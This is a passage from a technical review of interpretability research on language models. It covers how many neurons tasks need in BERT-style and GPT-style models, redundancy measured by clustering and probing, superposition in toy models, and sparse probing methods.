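Durrani and colleagues based their counts on accuracy instead. They trained a classifier on all of a model's hidden-state dimensions, ranked the dimensions by linguistic correlation analysis, and trained a new classifier on the top 1%. They then added 1% at a time until the new classifier's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original's. The table gives the number of neurons this took in four models, with each model's total in brackets. Transformer-ELMo is a version of ELMo built from transformer layers. Chunking means marking where phrases begin and end.

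| Task | BERT (9,984) | XLNet (9,984) | Transformer-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

Tasks that depend on sentence structure need more neurons. The number of labels doesn't fully explain this. CCG supertagging has over a thousand labels, but chunking has only 22 and still needs more neurons than part-of-speech tagging, which has 44. Model size matters surprisingly little. ELMo has less than a third as many neurons as BERT but needs almost as many for part-of-speech tagging, so its encoding looks three times as distributed when measured as a percentage of neurons.

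The counts depend heavily on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. If a loss of two points is acceptable, BERT needs 250 neurons for parts of speech, 600 for chunking and 698 for CCG supertags. More than half of the 1,500 CCG neurons therefore add the last point or so of accuracy, and there is no obvious cutoff between neurons that matter and neurons that don't.

Durrani and colleagues also found that selectivity for parts of speech in BERT rose from 14 points with all 9,984 neurons to 32 with the best 400. They take this as support for their selection, but selectivity would probably rise with 400 random neurons too, because a classifier with 400 inputs has far fewer weights to memorize words with than one with 9,984.

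The same study includes a masking test that keeps 20% of the neurons. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Task | BERT, top | BERT, random | BERT, bottom | XLNet, top | XLNet, random | XLNet, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 | 92.3 | 58.2 | 44.6 |
| Semantic tags | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 90.7 | 72.1 | 25.4 |
| Chunking | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 46.7 |
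| CCG supertags | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 | 76.5 | 63.7 | 62.4 |

For CCG supertags in BERT, the top neurons outperform random ones by only four points. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about complex tasks is more widely distributed and therefore more redundant. The minimal-set counts are consistent with this conclusion, although masking mainly tests how the classifier's weights are distributed.

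### Whether XLNet is more focused than BERT

BERT and XLNet need the same total number of neurons for every task in the first table, but they divide those neurons among the labels differently. XLNet uses a small set of neurons for each label, with little overlap between sets, while BERT uses larger sets that overlap. Suppose a task has two labels and needs ten neurons. One model might use a different five neurons for each label, while another uses all ten for both. A researcher could describe a neuron by a single label only in the first model.

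In all four models, interjections and the word "to" needed few neurons, and plural proper nouns needed many. The models differed more in which layers the neurons were in. BERT's top neurons came from every layer, whereas in each of the other models, most neurons for a given task came from a few layers.

The finding about XLNet is plausible, but it is based on classifier weights. A stronger L1 penalty leaves fewer neurons per label, and Durrani and colleagues chose their penalties through a search, so some of the difference could come from the classifiers. Neurons that appear exclusive to one label may also be exclusive only among the labels tested. A neuron selected for adverbs and no other part of speech could still respond to legal vocabulary.

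### General redundancy and correlation clustering

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi and colleagues distinguish general redundancy from task-specific redundancy. General redundancy is duplication within the model, regardless of the task. Task-specific redundancy covers all the neurons a particular task does not need, either because they duplicate others or because they are irrelevant to the task.

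To measure general redundancy, they grouped neurons by correlation clustering. The distance between two neurons $x$ and $y$ is

$$d(x, y) = 1 - |\rho(x, y)|$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation of their activations over a text. Two neurons that always rise and fall together have a distance of 0, and so do two that always move in opposite directions. The algorithm starts with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between clusters as the average over all pairs of their members. It stops when the closest clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold.

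For example, among four neurons, A and B might have a correlation of 0.9, A and C of −0.8, and B and C of −0.7, while D has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the others. The distance between A and B is 0.1, so they merge first. C is at a distance of 0.2 from A and 0.3 from B, an average of 0.25, so it joins their cluster if the threshold is 0.3. D is at a distance of 0.9 from the others, so it stays alone. The researcher then keeps one random neuron from each cluster, such as B and D, and removes the other two.

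Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers on the remaining neurons for eleven tasks. Four involve labelling words, and seven come from GLUE, a collection of tests on whole sentences, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives averages over all eleven.

| Threshold | BERT neurons left | BERT accuracy | XLNet neurons left | XLNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
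| No clustering | 9,984 | 88.3% | 9,984 | 87.8% |
| 0.1 | 8,072 | 88.3% | 8,503 | 88.4% |
| 0.3 | 4,935 | 88.3% | 5,194 | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 88.2% | 3,092 | 88.8% |
| 0.7 | 1,488 | 88.2% | 1,514 | 88.5% |
| 0.8 | 1,050 | 86.7% | 1,063 | 87.3% |

For its headline result, the paper uses a threshold of 0.7 and reports that 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's are redundant. The two percentages differ only because of an averaging error. XLNet's average of 830 neurons kept covers only the four word-level tasks, while BERT's average of 1,488 covers all eleven. Over all eleven tasks, XLNet keeps an average of 1,514 neurons, so 85% are redundant in both models. On the word-level tasks alone, 92% are redundant in both. This comparison therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that XLNet is more redundant than BERT.

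"Redundant" also suggests closer duplication than the method requires. At a threshold of 0.7, the method can cluster neurons whose average correlation is only 0.3, so a typical pair shares about 9% of its variance. At the strict threshold of 0.1, where clustered neurons are near-copies, the method removes only 19% of BERT's neurons.

Much of the remaining redundancy may come from counting the same dimensions repeatedly across layers, since a dimension can keep much of its value from one layer to the next. If every dimension were copied through all 13 layers, clustering would leave 768 neurons, a reduction of 92%. On the word-level tasks, about 790 of BERT's neurons remained at a threshold of 0.7 and about 760 at 0.8. Dalvi and colleagues also found that, at a threshold of 0.3, about 95% of clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring ones. This is consistent with each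 dimension changing gradually across layers, but also with duplication within a layer. Checking whether the neurons in a cluster have the same dimension number could settle the matter.

The accuracy of the full set is also a fairly easy standard to meet. For parts of speech, a classifier on BERT's layer 6 alone reached 96.3%, compared with 95.2% for a classifier on all 13 layers. Thousands of overlapping inputs evidently make the classifier harder to train, so removing some of them can raise accuracy even if they contain unique information. Some tasks also had small losses that the averages don't show. At a threshold of 0.7, BERT gained almost two points on CCG supertags but lost almost two on judging how similar two sentences are.

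### How many neurons a task can do without

To measure task-specific redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues used a minimal-set search like the one above, but accepted any set that kept 97% of the full accuracy. The largest set in BERT was 750 neurons, for chunking, so they claim that at least 92% of neurons are unnecessary for any one task. Part-of-speech tagging needed 290 neurons in BERT and 280 in XLNet. CCG supertagging needed 330 in BERT, compared with 1,500 and 698 under the stricter tolerances of the other study, so these counts are hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance used.

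Sentence-level tasks needed far fewer neurons. BERT could classify the sentiment of film reviews with thirty neurons, and could decide whether two questions are duplicates with ten, at an accuracy of 90.8% instead of 91.2%. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the network condenses its information into a few high-level sentence features.

However, the two groups of tasks used different models. For the word-level tasks, the researchers read activations from the original BERT. For the sentence-level tasks, they first fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on the task itself, then read the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of its input. Fine-tuning had already trained the model to put the answer in that vector. Ten neurons can therefore hold the answer after fine-tuning, but this is little evidence of how the original BERT represents the meaning of questions.

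Dalvi and colleagues used their results to make classifiers more efficient. For part-of-speech tagging, they kept only the embeddings and the first two layers, which left 2,304 neurons, then reduced these to 300 by clustering and ranking. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%. Skipping the upper layers cut the number of BERT parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million. Dropping neurons made only the classifier smaller. BERT still had to compute all 768 dimensions in the layers it ran, because each layer needs the full output of the one before.

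### What fine-tuning changes

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six GLUE tasks and searched the resulting models for part-of-speech, semantic and chunking neurons. In RoBERTa and XLNet, these neurons shifted towards lower layers, and classifiers trained on single layers also showed this shift. BERT kept its linguistic information up to about layer 9 for most tasks, while the other two began to lose it around layer 5. In the upper layers, classifier accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet.

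They also compared the top and bottom 5% of neurons for parts of speech. The scores are far too high for a masked classifier, so they evidently retrained these classifiers on the selected neurons.

| Fine-tuning task | BERT, top | BERT, bottom | RoBERTa, top | RoBERTa, bottom | XLNet, top | XLNet, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.9% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Sentence similarity | 95.9% | 94.6% | 95.7% | 85.9% | 95.1% | 88.1% |
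| Matching questions to answers | 96.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 84.3% | 94.7% | 10.3% |
| Sentiment | 95.9% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 60.4% | 95.0% | 35.2% |

The top row is the best evidence in any of these studies that a minimal set of neurons is one of many. In the original BERT, the 500 or so lowest-ranked neurons can be used to label parts of speech almost as well as the 500 highest-ranked. Dalvi and colleagues had acknowledged that they were looking for "only one minimal set".

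Fine-tuning reduces this redundancy in RoBERTa and XLNet. The top neurons barely change, but the bottom ones lose much of their information, presumably because the upper layers now serve the new task. BERT hardly changes. XLNet also had the weakest bottom neurons before fine-tuning, which supports the earlier finding that its encoding is more focused.

Experiments that remove whole layers give consistent results. RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 86.4% to 61.6% without its bottom six layers, while BERT's fell only from 84.0% to 78.4%. Without the top six, both fell by less than three points. The researchers attribute the difference to RoBERTa's reliance on its lower layers for linguistic information. But removing the bottom layers also gives the upper ones input unlike what they were trained on, and RoBERTa may be more sensitive to that change.

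### Why many small sets can work

A small minimal set does not imply a focused encoding. Suppose each of a layer's 768 neurons holds a nonzero multiple of a single score for the text's sentiment. The encoding is then as distributed as possible, yet a classifier can read the score from any one neuron.

The same reasoning applies to more complex information. Suppose that what matters for a task varies along $r$ directions, so that a word's vector is $x = Us$, where $s$ is a list of $r$ numbers and $U$ is a matrix with 768 rows and $r$ columns. Keeping only a set $C$ of $r$ coordinates gives

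$$x_C = U_C\, s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = U_C^{-1} x_C$$

as long as the square matrix $U_C$ has an inverse. If the directions have no special relation to the axes, almost any choice of $r$ coordinates meets this condition. Real activations contain other variation too, so a classifier will need more than $r$ neurons, but it may still have a huge number of sets to choose from. The size of a minimal set then reflects how many directions the task involves rather than how many neurons specialise in it.

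Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied redundancy in models that turn a whole text into one vector. Several were large language models adapted for this purpose and given instructions about what the vector is for. The researchers kept the first few dimensions and discarded the rest, without ranking them.

The gte-Qwen2 model has 7.6 billion parameters and produces 3,584-dimensional vectors. It classified texts almost as well with the first eight dimensions as with all of them. With only two, it scored 76.3, slightly more than the older E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions. Dimensions chosen at random worked about as well as the first ones, so there is no reason to think the first eight are specialized for classification.

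Other tasks needed more dimensions. gte-Qwen2 lost 0.8 points at sorting texts into clusters when the researchers kept 128 dimensions, and about 1.5 points at finding relevant documents when they kept 512. This order is expected, because searching for documents requires finer distinctions than sorting reviews into positive and negative. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites work by Takeshita and colleagues, who found that randomly removing up to half of the dimensions did little harm to classification or search.

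Tsukagoshi and Sasano also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. For gte-Qwen2 it was about 22 with instructions for classification and 32 to 36 with instructions for search. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) expresses the same idea as a redundancy ratio,

$$\frac{\text{number of dimensions} - \text{intrinsic dimension}}{\text{number of dimensions}}$$

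and applies it to the token embeddings of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The ratio was between about 90% and 98%, and it stayed near 98% from 410 million parameters upwards. With 1,000 dimensions, a ratio of 98% means an intrinsic dimension of 20. This is not a count of neurons that one could remove, because the vectors may vary along a curved surface that a linear classifier cannot describe with 20 numbers. But it does suggest that high redundancy is not peculiar to BERT or to small models.

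### MLP neurons in large decoder models

All the studies above concern hidden-state dimensions or embeddings. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) ran a comparable test on MLP neurons in three GPT-style models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3). Before a model began to answer a factual question, they tried to predict whether its answer would be false. They ranked neurons by how much their average contribution to the residual stream differed between true and false answers, then trained linear probes on selected neurons.

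The next table gives the results when each probe had as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (4,096 in Llama). The measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random false answer higher than a random true one, so guessing would yield 0.5.

| Probe input | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
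| Bottom-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Final residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models. One likely reason is that the method scores each neuron separately, so the top of the list can fill up with neurons that carry the same information. Comparing the selected neurons only with the residual stream or the bottom-ranked neurons would have made the method look successful. The study of general redundancy in BERT had no random-neuron control, so its 1,488 neurons may have been no better than a random 1,488.

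On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the neurons selected by the ranking beat random ones from the same layers at every set size from 4 to 256, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. A linear probe on 16 selected neurons did better than one on the whole final residual stream. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, selection helped less, and not at all in Qwen2.5. Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are efficient inputs for a probe but not the only ones that carry the information.

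*H-Neurons* (2025) uses a linear classifier with an L1 penalty, much as the BERT studies did, to look for neurons linked to false answers. But it chooses the penalty's strength using the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the language model's score on TriviaQA when the selected neurons are suppressed. The size of the set therefore depends partly on how well the language model performs without those neurons, which none of the BERT counts reflect.

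### Redundancy inside the model

A model may depend on a neuron even if a newly trained classifier can do without it. The model's later layers have fixed weights, so they cannot relearn how to read a property from the remaining neurons. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), switching off 0.12% of a language model's neurons, chosen for their impact, reduced its performance from 60.6% to 37.1%. Switching off the same number at random had a negligible effect. By this test too, most neurons seem dispensable, at least in small numbers, but the model clearly depends on a few of them.

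The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" illustrate redundancy. Shilov and colleagues switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers and tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six. The KL divergence from the original predictions, which is 0 when nothing changes, was 0.06 with all six neurons on and 4.56 with none.

The strongest neuron, in layer 14, brought the divergence down to 0.68 on its own, and to 0.07 together with a neuron in layer 5. Without the layer 14 neuron, the layer 5 neuron and another in layer 12 together brought it down to about 0.2. Several different pairs can therefore produce most of this reduction, just as several different sets of BERT's dimensions can support a classifier, although here the model's own later layers, rather than a classifier, have to use the result.

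Other groups of neurons are much less redundant. Shilov and colleagues found seven neurons that help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the name of a file. Removing just one of them, in layer 23, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

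## Superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons

Long before BERT, researchers argued about whether a few units or many should carry a piece of information. In a local code, each unit stands for one thing, such as a word, while a distributed code represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. Paul Smolensky, who defended distributed codes in 1986, noted that a linear network can be described equally well by its units or by its patterns, but that nonlinear units break this equivalence. Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that patterns of activity alone do not explain why anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Bau and colleagues present their translation study as a contribution to the debate over local and distributed codes, and conclude that "not all information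 is distributed".

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "distributed". A local code for sixteen items, each combining one of four shapes with one of four colours, needs sixteen neurons. A network could instead use four neurons for shape and four for colour, so that two neurons together represent a red triangle. Each feature (a shape or a colour) still has its own neuron in this code. A network could also give each item its own on/off pattern over just four neurons, since there are 2⁴ = 16 such patterns. This code has more features than neurons, which is superposition, and it fails when two items appear at once.

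### A model that stores more features than it has dimensions

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would ever produce superposition, so they built networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, each of which counts as one feature. A feature is 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

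$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets, or biases. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers assign to each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

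A network with two dimensions for five features stores more of them as they become sparser. When the features are nearly always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is 0 in 80% of inputs, it stores four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behave similarly. Without the final ReLU, a network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

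The smallest case shows why sparsity matters. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features that are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A single number $h = x_1 - x_2$ can store both, because a positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second. This fails only when both are active and cancel out, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and treating the other as always 0 gives an expected squared error of $p$. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 when both share a number and 0.01, fifty times as much, when one is dropped.

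Importance determines which features have to share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets, which they call its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each of two features that point in opposite directions has a capacity of 1/2, and each feature in a pentagon has 2/5. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. The best allocation gives a feature more capacity until a little more would reduce the loss further if it went to another feature.

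Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. The network gives a feature its own dimension if the feature's importance is above a threshold $\lambda$, which depends on how many dimensions are available. It ignores the feature if its importance is below $2\lambda/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the kurtosis of the features, and makes it share dimensions if its importance is in between. A feature that is 0 in 95% of inputs and otherwise equals plus or minus some fixed value has a kurtosis of 20, so such features share dimensions if their importance is between about $\lambda/10$ and $\lambda$. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

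### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, the five directions A to E have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart, with A along the first axis. The dot product is cos 72° = 0.309 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 between non-neighbours. Every bias is −0.31. The table gives the two hidden numbers that each feature produces on its own, then the network's output for three inputs.

| Feature | First axis | Second axis | Output, only A active | Output, A and B active | Output, A and C active |
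|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. B and E each receive 0.309 from A, which the bias cancels, and C and D each receive −0.809, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network therefore identifies A correctly but underestimates its value. Trained networks compensate by using longer vectors for the features. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, the output for a single active feature is almost exactly 1.

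Two active features can cause a worse error. If A and C are both active, each comes to 1 − 0.809 − 0.31, which is negative, so both read as zero. B lies between them and picks up 0.309 from each, so it falsely reads about 0.31. Neighbours such as A and B reinforce each other and read correctly. If each feature is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active in about 20% of inputs, and exactly two that are not neighbours in about 1%. Storing three additional features therefore causes large errors, but only rarely.

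The first hidden number responds strongly to A, weakly to B and E, and negatively to C and D, so it would look polysemantic if studied alone. But this hidden layer has no privileged basis. The output depends only on the overlaps between the five feature directions, and rotating all five together leaves those overlaps unchanged. An equivalent network could therefore have a different mixture of responses in its first hidden number. In this respect, the hidden layer is more like the residual stream or BERT's hidden-state dimensions than a layer of MLP neurons.

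The residual stream can hold features in superposition even if every MLP neuron represents a single feature. In GPT-2 Small, the 3,072 MLP neurons in each layer write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be orthogonal.

### When the hidden layer has neurons

To study actual neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. The ReLU makes the hidden layer's axes matter, and training often aligns features with them. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represents one feature when features are active at least half the time. When features are active 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features each have their own neuron, and the next three share the remaining two. At 4% or less, each of the ten features activates a different pair of neurons, which uses every possible pair.

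The hidden ReLU does not help these networks, and larger ones learn to get around it. The researchers therefore gave a third type of network a task that requires the ReLU: computing the absolute value of each feature. This normally takes two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons could serve only 20 features without sharing. With 100 features, each active 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 1%, many neurons served a single important feature, while others served many unimportant ones. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Networks can therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them, and the same layer can contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

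Elhage and colleagues also found that which features share space depends on how often they occur together. Features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions, while features that often occur together end up at right angles or, if there is no room, side by side. Networks trained on the same data might therefore mix the same features in the same way. A polysemantic neuron could then recur across training runs, which affects how to read the results on universal neurons.

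Several outside researchers quickly reproduced the basic results. The experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but the experimenters chose the features, made them sparse and rewarded the network for storing every one. Nobody has a list of the features that a language model represents.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, it cannot give each feature its own neuron. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might store two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons and a linear probe can separate the features perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and the features can still be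 recovered, rather than by how neurons respond.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that random starting weights sometimes favour the same neuron for two features. Training can then strengthen the overlap, even when plenty of neurons are free, because of penalties that encourage sparse activations or noise in the neurons. If 100 features each picked one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. Training should separate features that often occur together, because sharing a neuron causes errors, but there is little pressure to separate features that never occur together, because their overlap does little harm.

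*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists another proposed explanation, that a network copies one feature onto several neurons. The copies protect against noise but leave fewer neurons for other features, which then have to share. Some neurons may only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that measures of polysemanticity can fail to distinguish unrelated concepts from different senses of one word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may just detect the word.

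Removing superposition should make a network perform worse, because it would have to drop features, whereas removing chance collisions should not. Both causes of polysemanticity occur in toy models. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting training with negative biases produced more monosemantic neurons without raising the loss, even with fewer neurons than features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained language models.

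### Training against polysemanticity with SoLU

The closest thing to a test in real language models came in June 2022, three months before the toy models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function of a transformer's MLP neurons with one that favours features aligned with single neurons:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

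The fraction reduces a neuron's output more when other neurons are more active. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature that occupies one neuron therefore passes through, while one spread over many neurons nearly disappears.

On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function restored performance, and the researchers used this version to compare neurons. They looked at the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model it came from, and counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from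 33% to 42%.

LayerNorm probably also reintroduced superposition. It rescales every vector to a standard size, so it enlarges the spread-out patterns that SoLU has just shrunk. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He found that unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it, though the test was informal and he knew which examples came from which stage.

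Elhage and colleagues took the loss and recovery of performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. The pattern fits, because removing purely accidental polysemanticity should have done little harm to performance. But the team originally added LayerNorm to fix possible problems with activation scale, and fixing them could explain part of the recovery. They also later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability. A neuron can respond to one feature when strongly active and to several others when weakly active, so an activation function that reshapes the strongest activations can improve the score without making neurons monosemantic.

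### Storing features and computing with them

How much superposition a layer could support depends on how many features are active at once and how the next layer decodes them. In the results that Shi and colleagues collect, the number of dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of features. But if one fixed linear map has to decode any combination of $k$ active features, the number of dimensions must also grow almost as fast as $k^2$, as Garg and colleagues proved in 2026. A more elaborate decoder, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations, needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to $k$, according to a result from 2006.

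These results imply that a linear probe can miss a feature that is present. When two features are stored as $x_1 - x_2$, for example, no linear readout explains more than half the variance of either one, however rare they are, while a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

Computing features in superposition takes more neurons than storing them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, a network with $m'$ outputs in superposition needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. For storage alone, the number needed grows with $\log m'$. MLP neurons, which compute new features, should therefore have less room for superposition than the residual stream, which carries them.

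Training may not produce the solutions that a network could implement in principle. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that it did better than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the target, and found that it disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained the network on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, it handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each. In this network, whether neurons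 became polysemantic depended on the loss function as well as the number of features.

### How a crowded layer can have dispensable dimensions

Dalvi and colleagues called 85% of BERT's neurons redundant. This may be compatible with the idea that networks have too few dimensions and so store features in overlapping directions, partly because the 85% figure covers neurons from 13 layers, which may largely repeat one another. Superposition is a claim about one layer at a time, and each layer could hold more than 768 features in its 768 dimensions even if most neurons in the combined set are dispensable.

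Both claims can hold even within one layer, because a classifier needs only the features that matter for its task. Suppose a layer of 768 dimensions stores 10,000 features in random directions, and ten are active at a time, each with a value of 1. Reading one feature along its direction gives 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not, plus noise from the others. If we keep only $C$ coordinates and rescale, the noise has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{10/C}$. The table compares the full layer with a random 15% of it, counting a feature as active if its reading is above 0.5.

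| | All 768 dimensions | 115 random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the reading of one feature | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy for one feature | over 99.99% | about 95% |
| Features that falsely read as active | 0.06 | about 450 |

A researcher who tested any one of these features would find 85% of the dimensions nearly dispensable, but without those dimensions, a network that relied on all 10,000 features would be overwhelmed by false readings. Similarly, the BERT studies tested eleven tasks, which probably depend on a tiny fraction of what BERT represents, and trained a new classifier for each reduced set of dimensions. Features that are active once in a million words would hardly affect the average accuracy, and according to superposition theory, these are the features that should share dimensions.

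A distributed code explains this redundancy more easily than a local one. If each feature had one neuron and no copies, deleting a random 85% of neurons would erase 85% of the features. Success with arbitrary subsets of neurons suggests that information is spread out, but it doesn't show that there are more features than dimensions, because features at right angles to one another would also be spread out if they were rotated away from the neuron axes.

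The study also did not examine BERT's MLP neurons, so the 85% figure does not apply to them. A real conflict would arise if someone could remove most of a layer's dimensions from the running model without affecting anything it does. Antverg and Belinkov came closest when they set about 400 of 768 dimensions in an early layer of multilingual BERT to zero without causing more errors. But the model only had to reproduce words in its input, a task that may use very few of its features.

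## Sparse probing of GPT-style models

Toy networks can develop superposition during training, but this doesn't establish whether language models do. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of it in GPT-style models. They limited a probe to a handful of MLP neurons and measured how well it could detect a feature. A neuron may be dedicated to a feature if the probe can detect the feature from that neuron alone, but the feature may be in superposition if the probe needs several neurons together and none is enough by itself.

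### Choosing the best k neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most $k$ nonzero weights. Given the activations $a$ of one MLP layer, it predicts that a feature is present if

$$w \cdot a + b > 0, \qquad \lVert w \rVert_0 \leq k$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. The hard part is choosing the neurons. In the largest model of the study, a layer has 16,384 neurons, which form about 134 million pairs.

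Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to choose which neurons a sparse probe uses. The table gives the F1 score on new text, averaged over models and features, using the best layer for each. The last column gives the running time in seconds.

| Method | Neurons it prefers | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | Largest gap between average activations with and without the feature | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
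| F-statistic | Largest gap relative to the variation within each group | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | Activation reveals most about the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 probe | Largest weights in a classifier with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | Best set according to an exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The exact search keeps a lower bound on the loss for each set of $k$ neurons. It picks the set with the lowest bound, trains a classifier on it, and uses the result to tighten the bounds. Once the lowest bound reaches the loss of the best set found so far, no other set can do better. But this guarantee covers only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, because a full search would take too long. The search also often hit its 60-second limit before finishing.

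When a probe uses only one neuron, choosing it by mean difference works about as well as any other method. Mean difference had an advantage in this comparison, though, because the other methods could choose only from a shortlist of 1,024 neurons with large mean differences. For a feature with two values, it gives the same ranking as Probeless, which usually came third in Antverg and Belinkov's probing tests on BERT.

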